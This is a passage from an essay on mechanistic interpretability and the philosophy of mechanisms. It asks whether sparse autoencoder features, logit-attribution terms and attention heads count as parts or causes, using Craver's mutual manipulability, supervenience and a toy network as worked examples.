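Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features are a unique and complete list of indivisible units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. To test completeness, they trained autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Features unlike any in the smaller autoencoder, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve its approximation, so the smaller autoencoder must have missed something. Features with a close counterpart tended to make the approximation worse because they duplicated information already there.

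To test whether features are divisible, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It rebuilt each direction from an average of about four simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. The simpler directions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the originals, but a language model that saw only descriptions of them picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time.

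Leask and colleagues attribute the result to the pressure to use few features at once. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six features, but describing a blue square then takes two. An autoencoder with nine features can assign one to each combination and use one at a time. So whether "blue square" is one feature or two can depend on how many features the researcher allows.

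Fixing the number of features does not give a unique answer either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders of the same size on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting weights. Two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features in Pythia-160M and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia autoencoders, about 35 per cent of a typical one's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these had good explanations, so a feature can make sense to people even if a second run would not find it.

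A larger study found more agreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The two studies used different models and matching rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the approximation and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

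Together, the unstable features still occupied much the same subspace in each run, although their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 20 known features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the shared subspace but often failed to recover the individual features. The experiment shows that this mechanism is enough to produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them.

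They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, yet automatic explanations of the features could still score well. A high-scoring explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of anything the model learned.

### What this does to claims about features

Each of these studies varied the autoencoders and kept the model fixed. When a feature appears in one dictionary but not in another, the claim that it is part of the model is also a claim about the autoencoder.

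A defender could reply that all the features are parts, at different levels. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of these as an animal's real parts, and Williams and colleagues suggest the same attitude towards features that split in larger autoencoders. If the simpler directions make up the Einstein feature, both can be parts, one inside the other. But this reply doesn't work for different directions in the same plane, because neither contains the other. In that case the subspace is a better candidate for a part, and a role claim about it would still hold if the random seed changed.

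The non-uniqueness results mostly cast doubt on the stronger claim that a network consists of a particular set of features. Causal claims about a feature are safer, because if pushing the activity along a direction changes the answer, it does so whether or not another autoencoder would have found that direction. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units, for example by checking whether a population of neurons still carries the information without the neurons that respond to it most selectively.

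### The residual stream and direct logit attribution

A transformer also has an exact decomposition that doesn't require training an autoencoder. It uses the residual stream, an idea that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced. At each token's position, the stream starts as the token's embedding e, a list of numbers that represents the token. If the heads then add h₁, h₂ and so on, and the neuron layers add m₁, m₂ and so on, the final stream is

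r = e + h₁ + h₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …

Each possible next token has its own fixed list of numbers u. The model computes the token's logit by multiplying the matching entries of u and r and adding the results, written u · r. This operation can be carried out term by term:

u · r = u · e + u · h₁ + u · h₂ + … + u · m₁ + u · m₂ + …

Each term on the right is one component's share of the logit, and calculating these shares is called direct logit attribution. Real models also normalise the residual stream before this step, so researchers scale each share by the normalisation factor the model used in that run.

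Here is an invented case with a stream of only two numbers, where u is (5, 0) for "Mary" and (2, 3) for "John".

| Source | Added to the stream | Share of Mary's logit | Share of John's logit | Share of Mary's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | (1, 2) | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| attention head | (3, −1) | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| neuron layer | (−1, 1) | −5 | 1 | −6 |
| total | (3, 2) | 15 | 12 | 3 |

In the example network with x = 1, the shares of y are 1 for a, 0 for b and −0.3 for d. These equal their direct effects. Component c has no share because y doesn't include it. The input x has no share because it affects y only through the components.

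Researchers can divide the same total more finely. McCormick (2025) treats each head's output as a weighted sum of "messages" from the tokens it attends to, and each neuron layer's output as a weighted sum of vectors, one per neuron. This gives about 8 million messages for Llama 3 8B on a text of 8,192 tokens. *The Residual Expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the output by the paths from input to output. In the example network, b equals x − a as long as a is no larger than x. The output of 0.7 is then the sum of four paths: +1 through a, +1 through b, −1 through a and then b, and −0.3 through d. This splits b's earlier share of 0 into two terms that cancel.

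### Whether a summand is a part or a cause

The case for calling a share a part starts from the final step of the calculation, where Mary's lead of 3 is the sum −3 + 12 − 6. The head's share of 12 is a term in that sum rather than something that exists first and then produces the lead. Finding the shares requires no intervention, and they add up exactly.

But the head's share is four times as large as the whole lead, and a part can't be larger than its whole. Adding numbers also breaks the laws that Varzi gives for sums of parts. One law is that x + x = x, since putting a thing together with itself adds nothing, but 1 + 1 is 2. Another is that each thing summed is part of the sum. Since 0.7 = 1 + (−0.3), this would make 1 part of 0.7, and since 1 = 0.7 + 0.3, it would make 0.7 part of 1. Two different numbers would then be parts of each other, which antisymmetry forbids.

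A defender can answer that the whole is the calculation with its list of terms, not the resulting number. A bank statement, similarly, can include a payment larger than the closing balance. This answer also handles equal shares. If the whole were the number and two heads each added 0.5, then 0.5 would have to be part of the total twice, a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about the two letters "e" in "mereology". In the calculation, the two contributions are separate entries and therefore separate parts. On this view, a is part of the calculation of y and c is not, which is an improvement on saying that both are parts of the network. But b's entry of 0 is as much a part of the calculation as a's entry of 1, so having an entry is still not enough for a role.

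The causal reading starts when the head writes to the stream, before the model computes any score. Changing what the head writes would change the score even if every other component kept its value. Without normalisation, the share equals the head's direct effect under zero ablation. This effect can be larger than the net result because other causes can oppose it. But its size depends on what replaces the head's output. If the head's average output would add 10 to Mary's lead, the direct effect is 2 under mean ablation, compared with 12 under zero ablation.

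The two readings are compatible because the head's activity is an earlier event that helps cause the score, while the term it adds is part of the calculation of the score. One can also treat the terms as grounds of the total, which makes them neither parts nor causes.

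## Mechanistic constitution: the component is a working part of the mechanism

Philosophers who study mechanisms call the relation between a rower's strokes and the crew's rowing "constitutive relevance." *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) describes a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. A part is constitutively relevant to the phenomenon if it belongs to that collection.

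Craver and colleagues' main example is a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. Touch neurons convert the contact into an electrical signal, which travels through other neurons to the muscles. These neurons are relevant parts, but many other things inside the worm are not. Craver and colleagues argue that mechanisms are always for something the worm does, and that there is no mechanism of the worm as such. Constitutive relevance is therefore relative to an activity, just as a task role is relative to a goal state.

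### Neural networks as mechanisms

Several philosophers have applied this approach to AI. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform them and manipulating those parts to test the result. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Knowing that the label influenced the answer does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

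Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the vocabulary of mechanisms to a network that classifies images. The entities include neurons and filters, and the activities include sliding a filter across the image and setting negative values to zero. The process starts with the trained weights and an image, and ends with a probability for each class. Rabiza adds a step he calls recomposition, in which researchers build a model from the parts they identified. In one of his cases, researchers at OpenAI explained a circuit that detects curves and then set out to reimplement the algorithm in a new network.

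Some researchers demand more of a mechanistic explanation than others. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that recent work on causal interpretability reserves the term for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's intermediate activity, in addition to getting the outputs right. But a false explanation can also match the model's activity. In the example network, an explanation in which the unused copy c carries the signal to y would get every value right in both normal runs.

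For Kästner and Crook, a functionally relevant component is any structure that "serves to achieve a specific function within a system". The phrase "serves to achieve" leaves the same gap as Barack's "contributes to". Carl Craver's theory of constitutive relevance is the best-known attempt to fill that gap.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver set out the theory in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Let X be a candidate part and φ its activity, and let S be the whole and ψ the activity that needs explaining. X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if three conditions hold:

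1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
3. Some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

The changes must occur in the circumstances relevant to the request for explanation. They must also be ideal interventions in Woodward's sense, meaning that an intervention on one thing may affect the other only by changing the thing intervened on. The second and third conditions are symmetric, so only the first determines which of the two is the part.

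Craver modelled the account on three kinds of experiment in neuroscience, all of which have counterparts in networks.

| Experiment | With the worm | With a network |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | disable a touch neuron, touch the head, and see whether the worm still backs away | ablate a component and measure the output |
| Stimulation | drive the neuron with an electric current and see whether the worm backs away | force the component on, for example by patching in its activity from another input |
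| Activation | touch the head and record from the neuron | change the input or the task and record the component's activity |

Interference and stimulation experiments test the second condition by intervening on the part and observing the whole. Activation experiments, which are supposed to test the third, intervene on the whole and observe the part. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to evaluating claims about circuits, draws the same parallels for ablation and stimulation and criticizes most interpretability papers for reporting only ablation.

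An activation experiment is weak evidence by itself. Researchers often train a small classifier, or probe, to read a property of the input from a component's activity. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out which word the letters spelled from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. Likewise, reading a property of the input from component c's activity does not show that c represents that property.

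### What mutual manipulability gives for the example network

None of these philosophers discusses the example network, so this section's verdicts on it come from applying their definitions. The outcome is whether y is above 0.5, and the top-down test is to change x.

| Component | Does changing it change the outcome? | Does changing x change it? |
|---|---|---|
| a (main carrier) | yes: forcing it to 1 when x = 0 raises y from 0 to 1.0 | yes, from 0 to 1 |
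| b (silent backup) | yes: forcing it to 1 when x = 0 raises y from 0 to 1.0 | no, it stays at 0 |
| c (unused copy) | no | yes, from 0 to 1 |
| d (suppressor) | only at values it never takes: forcing it to −0.6 when x = 1 lowers y to 0.4 | yes, from 0 to −0.3 |

Component a meets the conditions in both directions, even though ablating it when x = 1 has no effect. The second condition requires only that some change to the part changes the whole, and forcing a on does this. A researcher who ran only the ablation would have missed this effect.

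Component d also passes, but for the poor reason that its two normal values, 0 and −0.3, leave y on the same side of the threshold whichever input the network receives. If the outcome were the exact value of y, d would pass easily.

Components b and c each pass in one direction only, and philosophers disagree about what follows. In his book, Craver treats success in both directions as sufficient to show that a part is relevant, and failure in both as sufficient to show that it is irrelevant. Taken literally, these conditions leave b and c undecided, and Craver and colleagues understand them that way. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that Craver repeatedly excludes parts in the book because they fail in a single direction. For example, he excludes the increased blood flow in the brain that accompanies thinking from the mechanism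 because the experiments do not satisfy the bottom-up condition.

The wording favours Craver and colleagues, but their reading makes the account much less useful for networks, because researchers need a verdict on standby components and unused copies. If failure in one direction is enough for exclusion, the account rules out both b and c. That seems right for c, but for b it depends on whether the activity is signalling the input in normal runs or continuing to signal it after damage.

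### Shared components

*The Neuroscience Lens* presents mutual manipulability as a way to separate a mechanism's working parts from its supplies. Cutting a factory's power line stops production, so the line is causally relevant to the factory, but it is not part of any manufacturing process. Similarly, according to the guide, the residual stream at the first layer is necessary for everything a language model does but is not part of the circuit for any one task.

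But the first layer's residual stream passes Craver's test when the top-down intervention is a change of input. At the position of "Mary", the stream holds the numbers that represent "Mary". Replacing "Mary" with another name changes those numbers, and ablating them changes the answer. So mutual manipulability does not exclude everything the guide is meant to exclude.

A better test from the guide is double dissociation, whose logic the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice set out in 1988. In a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs one ability but not another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. In GPT-2 small, one could ablate the Mary-and-John circuit and the "greater than" circuit separately and measure performance on both tasks each time. If each ablation harms only its own task, neither circuit is a general bottleneck. According to the guide, researchers usually skip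 half of this experiment.

Double dissociation tests whether a component is specific to a task, but a working part need not be specific to one. In Wimsatt's example, blood vessels take part in both circulation and temperature regulation. An attention head that ten tasks depend on could likewise be a working part of ten mechanisms.

### An intervention on the whole also changes its parts

The main objection to mutual manipulability concerns the third condition. According to Krickel's summary in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, the objection is that the account is inconsistent because it uses a theory of causation to define a supposedly non-causal relation.

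The difficulty in the example network is that no separate variable controls whether it does the task. Suppose the activity of the whole is turning x = 1 into a y above 0.5, and someone wants to stop this without changing the input. She can intervene on a, b or d, or she can overwrite y, which would leave the earlier components as they were.

Baumgartner and Gebharter turn this into a general argument in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016). The behaviour of a whole supervenes on its parts, meaning that it cannot change unless the behaviour of some relevant part changes. Any intervention on the whole therefore also changes a part, by a route that does not go through the whole. Such interventions are called fat-handed, and Woodward's definition rules them out.

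There seem to be three ways to describe the intervention. It might change the whole, which then changes the part, it might change the part, which then changes the whole, or it might change both directly. The first two descriptions require causation between a whole and its own part, which most mechanists reject, and under the third, the intervention is not ideal. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that Craver's account, combined with Woodward's theory, implies either that nothing is constitutively relevant to anything or that constitution is a kind of causation. The philosopher Bert Leuridan accepts the second result and treats constitution as causation that runs in both directions.

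Most of the others have tried to repair the account.

### Causal betweenness and matched experiments

One repair is to give up the idea that anyone intervenes on the whole. On this view, an activation experiment changes only the input. Touching the worm's head causes the neurons to fire, and their firing causes the movement. The relevant parts are those on the causal path between the touch and the movement. Harinen (2014) developed this idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* and accepted the surprising consequence that many relations between parts and mechanisms are causal.

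Craver and colleagues adopt causal betweenness as their account of what constitutive relevance is, and offer a revised test for detecting it. The test has four conditions, which together are sufficient:

1. With the starting conditions in place, inhibiting the part's activity prevents or alters the end result.
2. Stimulating the part's activity brings about the end result.
3. Bringing about the starting conditions, in a run that reaches the end result, also sets off the part's activity.
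4. The activity in the interference and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the activation experiment, and overlaps with it in size.

The last condition, called matching, excludes cases like d. Craver and colleagues illustrate it with the worm's touch neuron. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extremely fast firing can kill it, but brushing never makes it fire that fast. The neuron's normal activity is therefore not a step on a path from the brushing to the neuron's death. Similarly, changing x moves d between 0 and −0.3, and d alters the outcome only at values outside that range.

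Component a meets every condition except the first, because b takes over when a is inhibited. Craver and colleagues anticipate this kind of failure and, like Cummins, use kidneys as the example. Removing one kidney may have no measurable effect on the concentration of the blood, even though that kidney was helping to regulate it. They reply that their test is sufficient but not necessary, and that the kidney is still causally between the start and the end of the process. Component a is also causally between the two, since it receives the input and supplies all of the positive part of y.

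The kidney comparison fits component b less well, because both kidneys normally work and b normally does nothing. Craver and colleagues define betweenness for particular events. In a normal run, b contributes nothing to y, so no event involving b helps to carry the signal. In a run with a ablated, the input turns b on and b raises y, so b lies between the input and y. On this account, b is a working part of the damaged network but not of the intact one.

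The pair {a, b} passes the whole test. The interchange interventions on the pair already moved y across the threshold in both directions, and they used only values that the pair takes in normal runs, so the matching condition also holds. Researchers concerned about redundancy can therefore experiment on groups of components, as Gong and colleagues did when they ablated backup heads together with the heads they back up.

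Some things that never change also count as parts of a mechanism under betweenness. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the axle on which the pedals turn. Removing it makes pedalling useless, but nobody can drive the bicycle by acting on the bracket, and the bracket does not change when someone starts to pedal. Craver and colleagues count it as part of the mechanism because it is involved in an event between the pedalling and the movement. By the same reasoning, the constant factor g, which looked like background to the causes of y, would be a working part.

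### Whether betweenness is still constitution

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the new account abandons what made the old one interesting. In their view, the phenomenon is the way the worm's movements depend on touches, so touching its head changes only an input to the phenomenon. Changing the phenomenon itself would mean rewiring the worm's brain. They conclude that the new account describes an ordinary causal chain from input to part to output, which makes mechanistic explanation a kind of causal explanation. They also object that a test that gives only a sufficient condition for relevance can never show that a part is irrelevant, and that none of the three meanings they can find for "causally between" fits the experiments.

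The first complaint seems correct, but it matters more to philosophers than to someone assigning roles. Betweenness excludes c because nothing leads from c to y, which the methods for finding causes can establish on their own. The complaint about irrelevance causes more trouble in practice. Craver and colleagues can exclude c because it lies on no path to the output, but a researcher with only experimental results and no complete map of the connections could not use the matched experiments to exclude anything.

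Another difficulty is that causal betweenness includes components that oppose the result. If a bicycle's brake pad rubs against the wheel, pedalling turns the wheel against the pad, and the friction affects how far the bicycle moves. The rubbing therefore lies causally between the pedalling and the bicycle's movement, but few people would call it part of how the bicycle moves forward. Component d is in the same position if the task is to raise y. Craver and colleagues want their account to allow for inhibition, which many mechanisms rely on, but betweenness alone does not distinguish inhibition that a task relies on from inhibition that hinders it.

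### Regularity and abductive accounts

Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke define constitution without appealing to interventions. They start from J. L. Mackie's work on causal conditions, which Craver and colleagues think may help with redundancy. On their view, a working part belongs to a collection that is jointly sufficient for the phenomenon. The part is not sufficient alone, but the collection would not be sufficient without it. A different collection might also have been sufficient.

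In the example network, the phenomenon of y being above 0.5 occurs whenever a is 1 and d is above −0.5. Component a is necessary within this collection but insufficient without the condition on d. Another sufficient collection is b at 1 and d above −0.5. Both a and b therefore count as working parts, each in its own collection, even though they are redundant. Component d also counts, as something that has to stay within limits, like the bottom bracket.

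The result depends on which runs one includes. In the two normal runs, y is above 0.5 exactly when c is 1, so the regularities support c just as well as a, and b never reaches 1. Only runs with interventions on the components show that c makes no difference to y and that b could make one. The analysis avoids intervening on a whole, but in a network like this one it still needs experiments on the parts.

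Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling theory (2017) uses the objection to mutual manipulability as evidence for constitution. As Şerban and Holm explain in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, whatever changes a mechanism as a whole also changes some of its components, and nobody can break this link. This is to be expected if the components constitute the whole. The argument is abductive, since it infers constitution as the best explanation of the link.

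The behaviour of the whole can be taken to be the network's exact output, y. Since y is the sum of a, b and d, it can change only if at least one of them does, provided the final sum stays intact. Component c can be removed from the list, but a, b and d cannot, because changing any one of them while holding the other two fixed changes y. This gives the result many people would expect for a and c, but it also makes b a constituent of a performance in which b does nothing.

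| Account | a (main carrier) | b (silent backup) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability | working part | undecided, or excluded if both directions are required |
| Matched experiments | undecided alone; passes together with b | undecided alone; passes together with a |
| Causal betweenness | working part | working part only when a is missing |
| Regularity, over all possible runs | working part | working part |
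| No De-Coupling | working part | working part |

The accounts agree fairly well about a but disagree about b. Much of the disagreement arises because some accounts describe a single run and others describe everything the network could do. Betweenness suits a claim about what happened when the model answered a particular prompt, while the regularity account and No De-Coupling, applied as above, suit a claim about how the network is built.

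### Causing the result and being part of the performance

All these theories require a description of the phenomenon, and that description determines whether a component is a cause or a constituent. Williams and colleagues note that the search for a mechanism usually begins by characterising the phenomenon. In a neural network, a component's activity can cause the state at the end of the run, but it is part of the whole process from input to output.

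If component a caused that whole passage, a's activity would have helped to cause itself. David Lewis pointed out that, in general, a cause and its effect must not overlap. For instance, speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half.

According to Baumgartner and Gebharter, Craver and William Bechtel give two reasons for calling constitution non-causal. First, a working part belongs to its whole, while causes and effects are not parts of each other. Second, changes in a part and in the whole overlap in time, but causes come before their effects.

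One component can stand in both relations as long as the claims have different targets. A problem arises only when a claim switches targets partway through, for example by listing "the model finds the name" as a later effect of a Name Mover Head's copying.

People also say that a task affects its components. Craver and Bechtel (2007) split such statements, in which a whole seems to act on its parts, into a causal claim and a constitutive one. For example, when a person starts a game of tennis, her muscles use more sugar. Her decision to play causes nerve signals, which change her muscle cells. Those changes are part of her playing, so the game itself doesn't have to act on the cells.

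The same analysis fits the heads that Mohapatra and Bassett studied. The instruction comes first and causes the heads to respond differently, and their responses are part of carrying out the instruction. "The task changes the head's role" is a fair summary if readers don't take the task to be a cause in addition to the prompt.

### Training a task away

Changing the input is an easy top-down test to pass, as c shows. *The Neuroscience Lens* proposes a harder test, in which researchers train the model to stop doing the task and then check whether the component has changed. It says researchers rarely do this. This test comes closer to what Baumgartner and Casini mean by changing the phenomenon itself, since retraining a network is like rewiring a worm's brain.

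Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, ran experiments of this kind on GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. They trained the model further on altered sentences. In one set, each sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through the data, the correct name's average lead over the repeated name fell from 3.55 logits to −11.06.

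The heads' effects changed along with the model's behaviour. One of the main Name Mover Heads now raised the score of the repeated name and lowered that of the correct one. The Negative Name Mover Heads also reversed, and began to lower the repeated name's score. A third group, the S-Inhibition Heads, normally steers the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name. Ablating this group in the altered model had a negligible effect.

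In another set of sentences, the last word was a random name that had not appeared before. After three passes, "Mary" still had the highest score in a test sentence, at 21.70, but "Elizabeth", a name not mentioned in the sentence, had 21.40. By then the Name Mover Heads had completely lost their ability to copy the right name, so the goal state of "Mary" coming first persisted without the heads most closely associated with it. The researchers traced this loss to the S-Inhibition Heads, which had started to suppress attention to both names. A head can therefore stop performing its function because of a change elsewhere, so seeing it stop does not show where the important change took place.

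Chhabra and colleagues then trained the altered models on the original sentences. Performance recovered, and the heads resumed their earlier functions more strongly than before. To check whether the damage had spread beyond the known circuit, they copied each head's attention pattern from a model trained on the repeated-name sentences into the original model. All but a few of the heads with the largest effects were in the circuit. Results were similar for the "greater than" task, but all the experiments used a single small model.

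Improving the model's performance on the task also changed the components involved. When the researchers trained GPT-2 small on ordinary Mary-and-John sentences, the right name's lead rose to 11.56 after three passes. One backup head began to act as a regular Name Mover Head, and its direct contribution to the right name's logit rose from 0.4 to 1.8, so a component like b can become one like a. The Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the right name's logit, grew stronger instead of disappearing.

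Ablation had already shown that changing the heads changes the behaviour, so these results support the claim that the heads are working parts. But they do not resolve Baumgartner and Gebharter's objection, because training is a fat-handed intervention. It alters the heads' weights directly and so changes the parts and the behaviour together.

A component that training leaves unchanged may also be a working part. Suppose someone trains the example network to give y = 0 on both inputs. Training could achieve this by changing d from −0.3x to −x and leaving a and b alone. When x = 1, the output would then be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a would still supply the only positive term. The test handles c better. Since y does not depend on c, the error in y gives no signal for changing c's weights, so c would stay the same however thoroughly training removed the task.

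## Supervenience: no change in the outcome without a change in the components

Baumgartner and Gebharter's objection to mutual manipulability relied on the claim that a whole's behaviour supervenes on its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines a set of properties A as supervening on a set B if and only if no two things can differ in A without differing in B. In one of its examples, a forger copies an El Greco painting down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, so these supervene on the arrangement of the molecules. Authorship and price do not supervene on that arrangement, because El Greco did not paint the copy and it would sell for much less.

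Some kinds of role, such as functions on the selected-effect theory, also fail to supervene on a network's weights and activity. Suppose someone typed in weights at random and by luck got exactly those of the example network. The two networks would behave identically, but on this theory only the trained one could have functions.

Under the supervenience proposal, a set of components has a role in a task if the goal state cannot differ unless the set's activity differs. Such a set is a base for the goal state.

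### Weak, strong and global supervenience

In the 1980s the philosopher Jaegwon Kim distinguished weak from strong supervenience and compared both with a global form:

- Weak: within any one possible world, individuals with the same B-properties have the same A-properties.
- Strong: individuals with the same B-properties have the same A-properties, even if they are in different possible worlds.
- Global: possible worlds with the same overall pattern of B-properties have the same overall pattern of A-properties.

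These definitions carry over to networks if we treat each run as an individual and each setting of the weights as a world. In the example network, a = 1, b = 0 and d = −0.3 give y = 0.7. In a second network, where y = a + b + 2d, the same values give 0.4. Within either network, runs with the same a, b and d always have the same outcome, so the outcome supervenes weakly on those three. It does not supervene strongly, because the same values put y above 0.5 in one network and below it in the other. Weak supervenience is enough for a role claim about one trained network, but the claim may no longer hold if fine-tuning changes the weights.

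The global form suits goals that involve several runs. Suppose the goal is for y to be higher on the current input than on the other one. In a network whose a is stuck at 1, the run with x = 1 has the same component values as in the original network, and y is again 0.7. But y is now 1 when x = 0, so the run with x = 1 fails the goal, while the matching run in the original network meets it. The goal therefore does not supervene strongly on the activity in a single run. It does supervene globally, because if two networks match on both runs and add up y in the same way, the same output must be higher in both. The same is true of average accuracy.

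Kim argued that weak and global supervenience are too weak to guarantee dependence. *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong* replies that, for a large class of properties, both are equivalent to strong supervenience. But even strong supervenience does not guarantee dependence.

### Why covariation is not dependence

Supervenience is reflexive. The outcome supervenes on itself, since it cannot differ without differing, but it does not contribute to itself.

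Supervenience is also not asymmetric. In the two normal runs, a and the outcome differ only together, so each supervenes on the other, although only a contributes to the outcome. Supervenience can also hold in only one direction. If runs with ablations count, the pair {a, b} can be (1, 0) or (0, 1) while y stays at 0.7, so the pair does not supervene on the outcome.

A property that never varies supervenes on everything. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo supervenes on being dusty, because no two things can differ in the first property. If the network's goal were "y above −1", both normal runs would meet it, so over those runs meeting the goal would supervene on b alone.

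Finally, a supervenience claim does not explain why the covariation holds. In the normal runs, a and c settle the outcome equally well, a because y includes it in its sum, and c because it copies x, as a does. Only the explanation for a supports assigning a role, and it comes from examining the wiring or intervening, not from observing the covariation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes a worry dating to the 1980s and 1990s that supervenience might only indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determination itself.

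### Which states count as possible

The word "cannot" in the definition also varies in strength. In metals, the Wiedemann–Franz law relates electrical conductivity to thermal conductivity so that neither can differ without the other, but one could differ alone if the laws of nature were different. With a network, the researcher has to decide which runs count as possible, and this choice affects whether the outcome supervenes on the components. The table shows the result of applying the definition to the example network.

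| States that count as possible | Smallest bases for "y above 0.5" |
|---|---|
| the two normal runs | {a}, {c} and {d}, each alone |
| these, plus runs with one component set to zero | {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {c, d} |
| these, plus runs with several components set to zero | {a, b} |
| any combination of component values | {a, b, d} |

Over the normal runs, even the unused copy c qualifies, and so does d, which lowers y exactly when y is above the threshold. Component b does not qualify because it is 0 in both runs.

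Ablating one component at a time does little to correct this. The pair {c, d} still qualifies, although c has no effect on y and d lowers it. When x is 1, a single ablation leaves at least one of c and d at its normal value, which is enough to distinguish the run from one with x = 0. Zeroing a and b together rules out {c, d}, because y falls to −0.3 while c and d stay the same. That leaves {a, b} as the only smallest base.

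If components may take any value, the base must include d, because forcing d to −0.6 when x = 1 lowers y to 0.4. The base {a, b, d} contains exactly the components whose sum is y. But the range of possible states now includes every intervention on the components, and the result is the same as under Woodward's definition of a direct cause. Over a narrower range, the base can include components that contribute nothing to the outcome.

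### Readable information that the network does not use

Probing relies on the same kind of covariation. If a probe predicts a variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from a component's activity and is right on every input tested, then any two of those inputs with the same activity also have the same value of the variable. The variable therefore supervenes on the activity over those inputs. In the example network, a probe that outputs "yes" whenever c is above 0.5 would predict the outcome perfectly in normal runs.

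A variable can also supervene on activity in a way too tangled for any small classifier to read. Sutter and colleagues showed that even in a transformer with random weights, different inputs almost surely produce different patterns of activity in every layer. Everything the model outputs on normal inputs therefore supervenes on any single layer, even before training. A successful simple probe also shows that the information is easy to read, but not that the model uses it.

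Two 2021 studies, described by Hu and colleagues, documented this gap in language models. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties they do not need, and Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the information matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, in human vision, researchers can decode the category of what a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of these representations predict how the person will categorize it.

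### Heads that resemble the brain

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compares covariation with causal effect for the same attention heads. The experiment used a puzzle in which the solver completes a pattern, such as AAABAAA, with its eighth item (here B). In an earlier study, people had solved the puzzle with icons while researchers recorded their brain activity from the scalp and tracked their gaze. In the 2026 study, 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters solved it with words or symbols after seeing three worked examples.

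The researchers gave each head three scores. For the brain score, they measured how much the head's outputs differed between each pair of the eight patterns, did the same for the frontal brain signals, and correlated the two lists of 28 differences. For the causal score, they patched the head's average output from intact prompts into prompts with scrambled patterns and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In most models they estimated it with a faster approximation. The third score measured how well the head's outputs reflected the abstract pattern, regardless of whether the items were English words, German words or symbols.

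Like evidence of supervenience, a high brain score comes from comparing how two things vary without intervening on either. But it is not supervenience, because the head's output need not determine either the brain signal or the model's answer.

The brain and causal scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.017 across the models and never exceeded 0.077. The brain score's correlation with the third score averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. The researchers then set heads to zero in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. Removing the heads with the highest causal scores lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal, with the largest difference when 12.5 per cent of heads were removed. For the most brain-like heads, the largest difference was 12.8 points,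 when 24.5 per cent were removed. Brain-like heads did contribute somewhat to accuracy, since removing them was worse than random removal in 15 of the 17 models.

One group of brain-like heads attended to the odd item out, such as the B in AAABAAA, which people also tended to look at. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that best fitted this profile lowered accuracy only from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 per cent.

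Another group of heads attended to repeated items. Removing 130 of these heads from the same model lowered its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later heads with 100 per cent accuracy. The 130 heads therefore contributed something other than the information about the pattern that the classifier measured.

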